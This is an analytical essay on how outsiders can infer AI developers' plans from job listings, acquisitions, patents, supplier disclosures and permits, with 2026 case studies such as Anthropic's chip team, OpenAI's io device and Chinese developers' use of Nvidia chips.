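A developer might post 10 research jobs and 20 sales jobs every month. If it takes four months to fill a research job and one month to fill a sales job, its careers page will show 40 research jobs and 20 sales jobs. It will seem to be hiring twice as many researchers as salespeople when it is actually hiring half as many. Recording when each listing appears and disappears corrects this.

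The last two steps are to note the tools, partners and products named in the job descriptions, and to check the results against staff profiles and news of people joining or leaving. Profiles on sites such as LinkedIn can be out of date, and many researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic have the same vague title, "member of technical staff".

### Four developers in March 2026

Denain and Hutcheson collected the job listings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. At OpenAI and Anthropic, sales-related jobs had become the largest category.

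| Share of open jobs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales-related, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales-related, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Of which technical help for customers, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Of which technical help for customers, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The technical jobs are for engineers who help customers use AI, sometimes by working inside the customer's business. They made up about 60% of OpenAI's sales-related listings but about 35% of Anthropic's. Lindsay also saw OpenAI sending engineers to customers and Anthropic hiring more conventional salespeople. Because the two counts used different categories, their agreement makes the contrast more believable.

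The sales jobs don't show that either company had put research second. Anthropic spent most of its compute on research and development in the first half of 2026, while research made up 12% of its open jobs. Counting jobs makes a developer look more commercial than counting compute does, because a single researcher can use thousands of chips while a salesperson needs only a laptop. Denain and Hutcheson also give no earlier figure for research's share of open jobs, so their study can't show whether it had fallen.

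Lindsay found only seven research listings at OpenAI and suggested three explanations. The research teams might be full, OpenAI might be recruiting researchers privately, or it might have moved on from research to selling products. Lindsay preferred the third because OpenAI had 31 openings for engineers to build products. But a company would also need product engineers if its research teams were full or if it recruited researchers privately. The 31 openings are therefore weak evidence for any one explanation over the others, and what outsiders know about OpenAI's spending counts against the third.

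Listings are more useful for spotting new products, because a company has to advertise for skills it has never needed before. OpenAI, for example, hired people from the advertising business before it put advertisements in ChatGPT. In March 2026 it had 15 openings connected with a consumer device. One was for a camera engineer to work on a portable, battery-powered product, and another was for a researcher to run AI models on the device itself. Two jobs in Singapore suggested preparations for manufacturing. OpenAI also had seven openings in robotics and 21 for designing its own chips.

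The chip jobs were 3% of OpenAI's listings, so there were about 700 listings in total. The device, robotics and chip openings together come to 43, or about 6%, nearly as many as for research. That is a substantial investment in hardware for a company best known for a chatbot, although 43 openings could still lead to very few products.

DeepMind had nine openings in robotics and two in smart glasses. The robotics job descriptions suggested work on a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. DeepMind advertised few sales jobs because Google's own sales staff sell its models. Comparing the share of sales jobs across all four developers would therefore make DeepMind look misleadingly uninterested in customers.

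The same problem affects the labelling of training data. Elon Musk's xAI had 27 openings for this work and the other three developers had none. The others also use human labellers, but mostly through contractors. Small differences deserve even less weight. Anthropic had two government sales jobs aimed at national security and OpenAI had one, a gap that one hire could close.

Anthropic advertised several jobs overseeing data centres that outside firms would design and build, and three for lawyers to negotiate data centre contracts. It had already announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. The advertisements showed how it meant to divide the work with its partners, seven months before its S-1 described Anthropic Direct.

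### Six Chinese developers in June 2026

In June 2026, Wu and colleagues collected job listings from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba, partly to learn whether these companies still depended on Nvidia chips. The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China.

One ByteDance listing sought an engineer to speed up the system that serves its language models, using CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, both made for Nvidia's chips. An employer would hardly ask for those skills unless it ran its models on Nvidia hardware. Another listing, from ByteDance's research team, gave priority to applicants who knew Ascend chips, made by Huawei, or those of Cambricon, another Chinese designer. This second listing shows only that ByteDance was interested in Chinese chips, though Wu and colleagues call each listing a "smoking gun". ByteDance could be using the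 chips widely or testing a few.

Z.ai told applicants that it had trained its image model GLM-Image entirely on Chinese chips. The model has 16 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the company's largest. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to serve models but rarely use them for the main training of large ones. The job listings alone can't establish this, because they show which chips a company uses or is considering but not how many it has.

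Wu and colleagues found no mention in the job listings of renting chips in foreign data centres, which is one way around the American restrictions. This is very weak evidence that nobody does it, because a company that did would have good reason not to mention it on a careers page.

The conclusions about customers could be checked more thoroughly, using company accounts. Most of Z.ai's openings for winning customers were in sales to businesses, whereas most of MiniMax's and Moonshot's were in marketing. The accounts of Z.ai and MiniMax fit this pattern. Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure, while MiniMax earned around 70% of its revenue from consumer products. MiniMax also had openings in San Francisco and many other foreign cities, and it earned 73% of its revenue abroad, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai.

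This check makes it more likely that Wu and colleagues classified the jobs sensibly. Listings are most useful where they disagree with the accounts, since otherwise an analyst could just read the accounts. Z.ai, for example, had little foreign revenue but was looking for someone to win American customers among the world's 500 largest companies. That could be an early sign of expansion or a single optimistic listing that comes to nothing. The accounts for the next year or two should show which.

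Wu and colleagues left DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba out of this comparison. The AI teams at ByteDance and Alibaba may rely on their parent companies to sell their products, and DeepSeek had just one sales job among its 47 listings.

The study also shows how much a counting rule can affect a result. American developers asked for 5.5 years of experience on average, and Chinese developers asked for 1.6. The Chinese average includes jobs counted as needing no experience. Among listings that gave an explicit number, it was 3.4 years, which cuts the gap from 3.9 years to 2.1. According to one of the study's notes, every listing without a stated requirement was counted as needing no experience, but according to another, the rule applied only to campus recruitment.

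The averages also don't describe the people who already work at these companies. In *China's AI Workforce*, Gehlhaus, Boisson and colleagues (2022) analysed 6.8 million Chinese job advertisements from the first half of 2021 and found that most of the AI-related ones were for junior positions. They suggested that employers may find experienced people through referrals, social networks and universities instead. If so, the advertisements make Chinese AI teams look less experienced than they are.

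### Anthropic's chip team

Denain and Hutcheson found no chip-design jobs at Anthropic among the listings they collected in early March 2026, and wrote that the company had no internal effort to develop its own chips. On April 9, Cherney and Seetharaman (2026) reported for Reuters that Anthropic was exploring the idea, in *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say*. According to their sources, the company had not chosen a design or put together a dedicated team, and might still decide only to buy chips.

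On June 6, the engineer Clive Chan announced that he had left OpenAI, where he had been the second person hired for its chip programme. Pulse 2.0's *Clive Chan Joins Anthropic After Helping Build Custom AI Chip Program* (2026) reports that he had already started at Anthropic. On July 2, The Information reported that Anthropic had begun early work on a chip and had talked to Samsung about manufacturing it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly in talks with Samsung to manufacture custom AI chip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not yet decided what kind of work the chip would do.

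Anthropic confirmed on August 5 that it was building a chip design team and hiring engineers for it (Reuters, *Anthropic to build in-house chip design team for Claude, hire engineers*). It advertised salaries of $320,000 to $485,000 (The Next Web, *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*). Later that month it recruited Amir Salek, who had run Google's TPU business until 2022 (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware*).

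The Reuters report came nearly four months before the August advertisement, Chan's move two months before it, and the report about Samsung one month before it. An analyst who watched only the careers page would have learned of the project after all three. This order is probably common for new projects, because a company tends to recruit its first few specialists privately and to advertise once they know whom else they need.

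The lack of chip jobs in March was stronger evidence that Anthropic didn't already have a team of 20 or more chip designers than that it wouldn't start designing a chip within a year. Suppose an analyst initially put the probability of an existing team at 20%, and thought there was a 10% chance of seeing no chip jobs if the team existed and a 98% chance if it didn't. The probability would fall to about 2.5%. If Anthropic was going to start designing a chip within a year, the chance of seeing no chip jobs in March might still be 80%, since the project could easily begin later. An analyst who put the probability of such a project at 40%, and again assumed a 98% chance of seeing no chip jobs otherwise, should have lowered it only to 35%.

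Denain and Hutcheson were therefore probably right about the team, and Reuters's sources supported them a month later. But inferring from the missing listings that Anthropic had settled on buying chips would soon have proved wrong.

Chan's move was better evidence than the empty careers page, but it was still ambiguous. Anthropic runs Claude on four families of chips, and a chip expert could help it use all of them more efficiently. The move was stronger evidence because Reuters had already reported that Anthropic was considering designing its own chips.

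Although the listings came late, they contained details that the news reports lacked. In its advertisement for a silicon engineer, Anthropic (2026) told applicants that they would be among "a small number of people covering a large surface". The projects included setting up the early design process from scratch and then handing the work to an outside chip company at regular intervals. Anthropic evidently planned to do part of the design itself and leave other parts to partners. The engineers would also help decide which components to build, buy or license, so the programme was at an early stage.

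In an advertisement for a programme manager, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided to take design authority" over its hardware. In the engineer's advertisement, it left open where it would take that authority and where it would rely on partners. Both statements can be true if Anthropic had decided to control the overall design but had not yet decided how much of the detail to delegate.

The engineer's listing also shows how counting listings can understate a company's hiring plans. It covered eight specialisms and three cities, and Anthropic said it was opening searches across all eight. A count would record one job, compared with OpenAI's 21 in March, although Anthropic might have wanted eight or more people.

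By early November, the team had 15 people, according to The Information as cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic is using Claude to design its own AI chips* (2026). At the middle of the advertised salary range, 15 people would cost about $6 million a year before shares and benefits. Cherney and Seetharaman reported an industry estimate that designing an advanced chip can cost roughly half a billion dollars. Hiring the team therefore showed that Anthropic was willing to spend about 1% of that amount each year on salaries, and the company could still have cancelled the project cheaply. A manufacturing contract with a large advance payment would be much stronger evidence that it meant to finish.

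OpenAI's experience gives a rough idea of how long that might take. Chan joined its programme around the beginning of 2024, and OpenAI unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. At the same pace, Anthropic would unveil its own around the end of 2028, although Claude's help with the design might shorten that. Until then Anthropic will have to keep buying or renting other companies' chips whether or not it is committed to its own, so those contracts reveal little about the project.

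### Unfilled jobs and unadvertised hires

Job advertisements carry some information about a company's future. In *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?* (2020), Elizabeth Gutiérrez and colleagues found that when listed companies advertised more jobs, their financial performance tended to improve afterwards. The link was stronger for advertisements that reflected growth than for those replacing people who had left. This supports using advertisements to judge whether a company expects to grow. The study did not test whether they reveal what the company is trying to achieve, which is harder to measure.

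Many advertised jobs also remain unfilled. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. Greenhouse, a recruitment software company whose customers include Anthropic and DeepMind, estimated in 2024 that between 18% and 22% of the jobs advertised through it in a typical quarter were "ghost jobs", which led to no hire. That figure covers all its customers, so the share at AI developers may be higher or lower. Some companies leave an advertisement up to collect applications for later, and others lose the budget or never find the right person.

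Unfilled jobs change each category's share of the total only if the proportion left unfilled differs between categories. In the invented example above, the developer advertised 84 research jobs and 217 sales jobs in the second year, or 2.6 sales jobs for every research job. If it failed to fill 40% of the research jobs but only 10% of the sales jobs, it would hire about 50 researchers and 195 salespeople, or nearly four salespeople for every researcher. The listings would then show what the developer wanted more accurately than what it got. That may make them the better measure of its priorities, provided it was really trying to fill the jobs.

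Other people are hired without an advertisement that an outsider could count. Steven Davis, Jason Faberman and John Haltiwanger found in 2013 that 42% of hires in the United States took place at workplaces that had reported no vacancies at the end of the previous month. Many of those workplaces had opened and filled a job within a few weeks, and monthly copies of a careers page would also miss such jobs. Listings also don't show people who join when a developer buys their company.

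Companies rarely hire senior people through job advertisements. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers directly from OpenAI, DeepMind and other rivals for a new superintelligence laboratory, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached some of them himself. Those hires were a much clearer sign of Meta's turn towards advanced AI than its job advertisements were. Meta also offered some researchers pay worth many millions of dollars, which makes the hires closer to a costly signal than a job listing is.

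Data on where people move can fill some of these gaps. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks professional profiles, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. An analyst has to allow for the sizes of the companies before drawing strong conclusions from such a ratio. If one company has 2,000 engineers and another has 500, and 2% of each company's engineers move to the other in a year, 40 will join the smaller company and 10 will join the larger one. The smaller company would seem four times as attractive even though engineers at both were equally likely to switch.

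Growth has a similar effect, because a fast-growing company has more jobs to offer. In 2023, Anthropic's staff grew from 85 to 300 and OpenAI's from 375 to 770, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. At least 215 of Anthropic's 300 people had therefore been there less than a year. At that pace, new recruits can change the balance between research and sales within months, and a staff list soon goes out of date.

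SignalFire's retention figures depend less on company size. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. But people stay for many reasons, including shares they would lose by leaving, so a high rate doesn't show that staff agree with the company's aims.

Who leaves a company and what they say about it can be more informative than the number of departures. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he complained publicly about the company's priorities and then joined Anthropic to continue similar work. By contrast, The Decoder's *Anthropic poaches OpenAI's second-ever chip engineer as both companies race toward IPOs* quotes Chan as doubting that there was "a better chip design team anywhere" than the one he was leaving. People have good reasons to be polite about a former employer, especially if they still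 own its shares, so Chan's praise is weaker evidence than Leike's complaint. But his departure didn't indicate that OpenAI was giving up on chips, since the company had been advertising 21 chip jobs three months before he left and unveiled Jalapeño the same month he left.

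## Reading acquisitions and patents

A developer that needs a whole team quickly can buy the company that employs it. A purchase costs far more than a job advertisement and is harder to undo, so it is usually better evidence of what the developer intends. But one purchase can serve several purposes, and the buyer normally announces only the flattering ones.

### What to ask about a purchase

An analyst should first ask whether the developer wanted staff, a product, data, customers or the removal of a competitor. A buyer that closes the product within months and gives the engineers other work probably wanted the staff. A buyer that wanted to remove a competitor would also close the product, so the analyst has to check whether the two companies' products competed. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated in 2021 that 5–7% of the drug-company acquisitions they studied served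 to stop a competing project. The rate in software may differ, but their estimate suggests that the analyst should initially treat this motive as unlikely.

The next step is to compare the price with the buyer's resources. A $200 million acquisition is a minor expense for Microsoft but could bankrupt a small start-up. The form of payment also matters, because a developer with a very high valuation may spend shares more freely than cash. Paying in shares gives up part of the company but leaves its cash available for chips.

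The analyst should then check what happened to the product and the people a year later. In a study of American high-tech start-ups, J. Daniel Kim found that 33% of workers who joined through an acquisition left within a year, compared with 12% of ordinary recruits. The loss of a third of an acquired team therefore does not necessarily mean the buyer has changed its plans.

### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

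In some of the largest AI deals, the buyer pays a start-up for a licence to its technology and hires its founders and best engineers, without legally acquiring the company. The start-up passes much of the money to its investors and carries on with its remaining staff. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired two of the three founders of the chatbot company Inflection and most of its roughly 70 staff. It reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence.

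These deals tend not to appear in merger records. American law requires a company to notify the antitrust authorities before it buys voting shares or assets above a certain value ($126.4 million in 2025). Hiring a start-up's staff doesn't count, and neither does taking a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The authorities also keep the notices confidential, so outsiders see few of them. Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that it could treat the Inflection deal as a merger, and then cleared it.

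A list of acquisitions can point to the wrong company. In May 2025, newspapers reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which made a coding tool, for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed. In July, Google paid a reported $2.4 billion for a licence and hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers. Days later, the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company. The list would include Cognition's purchase but omit Google's deal, because Google did not acquire the company.

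To catch such deals, an analyst can watch for several people moving from one start-up to the same employer in the same week, or for investors receiving a payout from a company that still exists.

### Three deals and what they predicted

The prices below come from Fortune (2025) for io, Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) for Scale AI, and The Information for Bun. The Bun figure is the price under discussion shortly before the deal. The last column divides each price by the buyer's value at the time, which was $300 billion for OpenAI, roughly $1.75 trillion for Meta and, according to Fortune (2026), $183 billion for Anthropic.

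| Deal | Price | Share of the buyer's value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI buys io, May 2025 | $6.5 billion in shares | 2.2% |
| Meta buys 49% of Scale AI, June 2025 | About $15 billion in cash | 0.9% |
| Anthropic buys Bun, December 2025 | "Low hundreds of millions of dollars" | About 0.1% |

io was a year-old company that Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief, had co-founded to make AI devices. It had about 55 hardware engineers, software developers and manufacturing specialists, according to Waters (2025), in *OpenAI to Acquire Io, Plans Consumer AI Hardware Push*, so the price came to about $118 million a head. Ive's design firm, LoveFrom, stayed independent and agreed to do design work across OpenAI. OpenAI already owned 23% of io and paid about $5 billion for the rest, as ChannelNews' *OpenAI Acquires Jony Ive’s AI Hardware Startup in $6.5 Billion Deal* reports.

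OpenAI might have bought Jony Ive's startup io to sell a device of its own, to improve the design of its apps, or to keep Ive away from competitors. The manufacturing specialists who came with the purchase were the strongest evidence of its purpose, because only a device required them. An analyst could therefore have predicted a physical product with some confidence.

The release date was harder to predict. At the time of the deal, McKay expected the first products in 2026 (*OpenAI Buys io, Jony Ive's AI Hardware Company for $6.5 Billion*). A month later, in a trademark dispute over the name "io", one of the company's founders told a court that the first device was at least a year from going on sale. In February 2026, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* relayed a report that a speaker was planned for early 2027, a lamp was in development, and glasses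 were under consideration.

Later leaks also described a speaker. *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (Constantin, 2026) relays Bloomberg's description of a device with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own. Free Press Journal's *What Is OpenAI's First-Ever Hardware Device?* gives a price above $300 and a possible launch in 2027, and mentions a legal dispute with Apple. OpenAI's 15 job openings for a consumer device in March 2026 were consistent with these reports. The purchase was a good guide to what OpenAI would build, but not to the timing.

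Meta's deal with Scale AI, which supplied labelled training data to most leading developers, was closer to a hire than a takeover. Meta's 49% stake carried no voting rights, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. The Decoder cites a CNBC report that Meta chose this structure to avoid the regulatory risks of buying the whole company. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* points out that the Federal Trade Commission was already pursuing Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

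The price is some evidence of what Meta wanted. Reports of the sum vary, but $14.3 billion for 49% values Scale at $29.2 billion, up from the $13.8 billion at which investors had valued it a year earlier. At the old valuation, the stake would have cost $6.8 billion, which is $7.5 billion less. Some of the difference must reflect Scale's growth, and some of it probably paid for Wang and the colleagues who went with him. Wang's cash and shares from the deal were worth more than $5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale’s `AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025).

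Meta also got priority access to Scale's data. Business Recorder's *Meta finalizes $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI* suggested that Meta might also learn what data its rivals were requesting. The rivals could see this too, so an analyst should have expected them to leave Scale. *Meta Finalizes $14.8 Billion Scale AI Investment, Wang to Head Superintelligence Effort*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, soon listed Google and Microsoft among the customers moving away. In July 2025, Scale laid off 14% of its staff.

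If Meta had invested in Scale mainly for its data, Meta's new laboratory should have relied heavily on Scale. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that the laboratory's researchers were also using Scale's competitors and thought some of Scale's data was poor, which Meta disputed. The safer prediction was that Meta would try again to build a leading model under new management. That prediction came true in spring 2026, when Wang's laboratory released Muse Spark. Meta kept the model's weights private.

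Bun is a free program for running and testing code written in JavaScript, the main language of websites. When Anthropic acquired the company behind Bun, it was buying part of its own product, because Claude Code, its coding agent, reached customers as a Bun program. As Bun put it when announcing the deal, "If Bun breaks, Claude Code breaks." The company had raised $26 million and had no revenue, according to *Anthropic acquires Bun* (Willison, 2025), so Anthropic was not buying it for its sales. Anthropic said that Claude Code's revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion in November, and promised to keep Bun open source.

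Anthropic is much more likely to have bought Bun to secure a critical supplier than to shut out rivals, because Bun's licence lets anyone copy and modify the code. If so, Anthropic would keep both the product and the team, and would put Claude Code's needs ahead of other users' needs when they conflicted.

Anthropic did keep them. In July, Bun (2026) disclosed that its founder, Jarred Sumner, and others on the team worked at Anthropic, and that Sumner had used an unreleased Claude model for much of a complete rewrite of Bun in another programming language. In *Bun v1.4.3*, Sumner (2026) announced another free public release in October, ten months after the purchase.

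The evidence about whose needs came first is more mixed. Claude Code had used the rewritten Bun since June 17, which Willison (2026) confirmed in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* by searching the files on his computer. Other users could install a test version, but *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) did not announce the stable one until August 20, 64 days after Claude Code began using the rewrite. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, complained of missed dates and the longest gap between stable releases since 2022. The delay could mean that Anthropic neglected outside users, or that its own product was a convenient place to test risky new code.

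Nothing about the purchase indicated that Bun would become a showcase for AI programming. In the month before Piirainen wrote, an automated account made 15,800 changes to the code and Sumner made 790.

Anthropic's purchase of Bun added little to what Claude Code's revenue already showed about its interest in coding. The price was 0.1% of the company's value, so Anthropic risked little money. It made a similar purchase in February 2026, when it bought Vercept to help Claude operate computers, according to *Anthropic Acquires Bun* (2025) from the deal database PrivSource.

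### How patents become visible

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for about 20 years, in exchange for publishing how it works. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing. On December 5, 2026, an analyst could therefore see most applications first filed before June 2025 but few filed later.

Some patent applications become public later or earlier than usual. An American applicant that doesn't file abroad can keep its application secret until the patent is granted. A company that pays for fast examination may receive its patent in under a year, which makes the patent public. In China, applicants can ask for early publication, which makes Chinese filings look more up to date than American ones.

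The 18-month delay hides a much larger share of a developer's patent filings when they are growing quickly. If filings triple every year, those more than 18 months old make up 1/3^1.5, or 19%, of all its filings to date. If they grow by 10% a year, the figure is 87%.

Patent offices label each application with classification codes, which let an analyst search by subject. G06N 3 covers neural networks, including chips built to run them (G06N 3/063). B25J covers robot arms, and G06Q 30/0241 covers advertising. A sudden run of advertising codes from a chatbot company would be a useful warning, although the analyst would see it a year and a half after the filings. The analyst also has to search under the right names, because OpenAI files as OpenAI OpCo and many of Google DeepMind's patents belong to DeepMind Technologies.

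Citations help separate important patents from trivial ones. Bronwyn Hall, Adam Jaffe and Manuel Trajtenberg found in 2005 that companies with one extra citation per patent had a market value about 3% higher. But older patents have had more time to be cited, so an analyst should compare only patents of the same age. Citations are also poor evidence that one company learned from another. Juan Alcácer and Michelle Gittelman found in 2006 that patent examiners, not inventors, had added almost two-thirds of the citations on the average American patent.

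### Why companies file, and why they keep quiet

A company may file for a patent to stop others from copying its invention, to deter lawsuits with the threat of a countersuit, or to have something to trade in negotiations. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 American industrial laboratories and reported in 2000 that most industries relied more on secrecy and on being first to market than on patents.

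Developers have especially good reason to keep their training methods secret. They train models inside data centres that competitors can't enter, so if one developer patented a better method, rivals could read the patent and use the method with little chance of being caught. American courts have also made some software patents harder to defend since 2014, when the Supreme Court ruled that carrying out an abstract idea on a computer doesn't make it patentable.

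OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively. Its early filings followed its products closely. In March 2023, for example, it applied to patent a way of connecting language models to outside software and announced ChatGPT plugins the same month. The patent came out a year later, when anyone interested had already seen the product.

### Comparing the numbers

In 2024, the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, counted about 54,000 generative AI inventions with patent applications published between 2014 and 2023. Over 38,000 came from China and about 6,300 from the United States.

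| Company | Generative AI inventions, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 2,074 |
| Ping An | 1,564 |
| Baidu | 1,234 |
| Alibaba | 571 |
| Alphabet, including Google | 443 |
| ByteDance | 418 |
| Microsoft | 377 |

OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the 20 leading applicants. Because of the delay, most of the inventions date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

These counts are a poor measure of research strength. Ping An, an insurance company, had three and a half times the count of Google, which invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Chinese local governments long paid companies to file patents, and an earlier survey by the same agency found that applicants extended only about 4% of China's AI patents to other countries. Applicants usually pay for protection abroad when they expect a valuable invention to sell worldwide, so counting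 only inventions filed in at least two countries gives a fairer comparison.

OpenAI and Anthropic's small patent counts are weak evidence about their research. Both companies are young, have grown very fast, and have good reasons for secrecy. A handful of patents is also too small a sample to show what a company works on. Suppose 20% of a developer's inventions concern chips. The chance that none of its patents concerns chips is 41% (0.8⁴) if it has four patents, and about 0.01% if it has 40. Mary Benner and Joel Waldfogel showed in 2008 that small samples also distort comparisons between companies, and suggested using broader categories and larger samples.

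### How well patents track research

Firms that spend more on research tend to patent more. In a 1990 review, the economist Zvi Griliches reported that research spending explained about 90% of the differences in patenting between firms, partly because big companies do more of both. Spending explained only about 30% of the changes within one firm over time, which is the relationship an analyst following a single developer has to rely on.

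The mix of subjects in a company's patents may be more informative than the total number. In 1986, Adam Jaffe described each firm by the share of its patents in each technical class, and measured how closely two firms' mixes matched on a scale from 0 to 1. The same calculation can compare a company with its own past. If a developer's patents moved from 80% software and 20% chips to an even split, the score would be 0.86. That would be a noticeable change for a company with hundreds of patents, but could easily be chance for one with ten.

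Research papers usually reveal AI methods sooner than patent applications do. Google first applied to patent the transformer in May 2017 and published a paper explaining it that June. The application wasn't due to appear until November 2018.

Patents are more useful for devices and chips, because competitors can learn the design by taking the product apart once it is on sale, and because copying is easier to prove. Google announced its first TPU in May 2016 but revealed little about the design. A patent application published that November described the grid of multiplying units at the chip's centre, more than four months before Google released a detailed paper.

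A chip patent doesn't show that its owner will build the chip. Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis found in 2001 that chip companies began filing for many more patents in the mid-1980s, largely to have something to trade when rivals threatened to sue. An application also typically costs less than a month's pay for one of Anthropic's chip engineers.

The delay limits what outsiders can learn from patents about the newest hardware projects. If the io team filed an application in July 2025, when OpenAI completed the purchase, it would normally be published in January 2027, around the time the speaker was expected. Trademark applications become public within days. OpenAI filed one in January 2025, four months before the io deal, covering headphones, glasses, watches and humanoid robots, but the list was too long to give much idea of which device would come first.

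Anthropic's chip programme was in its early stages in July 2026. A patent application filed that month would be published in January 2028, long after the programme's existence became known. But if Anthropic takes as long as OpenAI did to unveil a chip, the application could still describe parts of it most of a year before the unveiling.

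## Tracing purchases through suppliers, permits and satellite images

A developer's patent applications may stay hidden for 18 months and its contracts for longer, but it has to involve landlords, lenders, utilities and local officials to fill a building with chips. Many of them have to report what they are doing. Analysts call an official disclosure by a supplier, customer or investor a counterparty filing. Permits and satellite images can then help show where the developer's chips are and roughly how many there could be.

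### Which suppliers name their customer

Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings by other organisations that named Anthropic from January 1 to July 17, 2026, before Anthropic had published any filing of its own. Most came from investment funds with a small stake, and an analyst can ignore them. A few were valuable. In July, for example, the data centre landlord TeraWulf reported that a subsidiary had leased about 401 megawatts in Hawesville, Kentucky, to Anthropic for 20 years.

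Many suppliers leave the customer's name out of their filings. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's November prospectus with everything its business partners had filed that year and found 18 relationships. Both sides named each other in four of them, only Anthropic named the partner in eight, only the partner named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two.

A supplier is more likely to name its customer when their agreement is large relative to the supplier's revenue, because a company has to disclose what matters to its own investors. Akamai named Anthropic, whose agreement was worth about $1.66 billion a year, or 39% of Akamai's revenue. Google's agreement was worth ten times as much, but only 4% of the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, which referred only to "a private company". Microsoft didn't name Anthropic either. Amazon did, although their agreement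 was worth only 1.5% of its revenue, perhaps because it also held notes and shares in Anthropic that it valued at $238.7 billion.

If a very large supplier's filings don't mention a deal, that is therefore almost no evidence against it. The omission is much stronger evidence when the supplier is small, but it isn't conclusive. CoreWeave, for example, announced its Anthropic contract only in a press release.

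An analyst can sometimes identify an unnamed company by comparing documents. In an SEC filing about its guarantee of $29 billion of chip debt, Broadcom called the beneficiary "a customer", but it named Anthropic in a press release about the same financing.

### The SpaceX contract

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The site belonged to SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI and begun renting out some of its chips. Anthropic put the capacity at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips but did not give a price.

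Two weeks later, SpaceX gave the price in its prospectus. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June, for capacity at Colossus and a newer site, Colossus II. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The total in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) assumes the agreements run to full term.

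The contract's price may also indicate how urgently Anthropic needed compute. SpaceX's final prospectus, in June, listed about 325,000 chips. At $1.25 billion a month, each chip cost about $5.27 an hour, whereas Epoch AI had assumed $1.50 to $3 for the chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5. Newer and faster chips probably explain part of the difference, but the price is also consistent with the premium that Anthropic later reported paying for short-term compute.

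The exit clause in SpaceX's deal with Anthropic was real, but an analyst should notice that SpaceX gained by emphasising it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) recounts that SEC staff asked SpaceX on May 29 whether it had considered filing the agreements themselves. A company must file an ordinary business contract if its business substantially depends on that contract. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on Anthropic, because it could easily find other customers and either side could leave on 90 days' notice.

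The $1.25 billion figure was out of date within months. On October 22, SpaceX reported that an unnamed "Customer B" had provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $1.68 billion a month. An analyst who guessed that Customer B was Anthropic could have calculated that payments were a third above the June rate. Four days later, Anthropic's S-1 listed a rate of about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Bloomberg reported on October 29 that Customer B was Anthropic, though neither company has stated this in its filings.

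### Utilities, customs and government contracts

Utilities often need permission to build for a large data centre, and have to apply long before it opens. In autumn 2024, the utility Entergy asked Louisiana's regulators to approve three gas power stations for a data centre in the north of the state. Meta announced the site weeks later.

Customs records are less useful for AI chips than for most goods. The United States publishes details of cargo that arrives by sea but doesn't publish the same details for air freight. Data companies sell searchable copies of the sea records, though importers can ask officials to withhold their names. Many AI servers reach American data centres by plane from Asia or by truck from Mexico, so a search of sea cargo would probably miss most of them.

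Government contract databases mainly record what a developer sells. They can show that it is willing to do military work, for example, though they omit classified contracts. The stated value of a contract is often a maximum. The Defense Department's June 2025 notice of a contract with OpenAI gave a value of $200 million, but the department committed only about $2 million at the start.

### Linking a building to its user

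Satellite images can show that somebody is building a data centre, but linking it to a developer takes several steps. The procedure below is based mainly on Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group tracks large data centres.

1. Find the site through news reports, company announcements or freshly cleared land. Epoch found Amazon and Microsoft data centres in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's.
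2. Check that it is a data centre. Look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse seldom has all of them.
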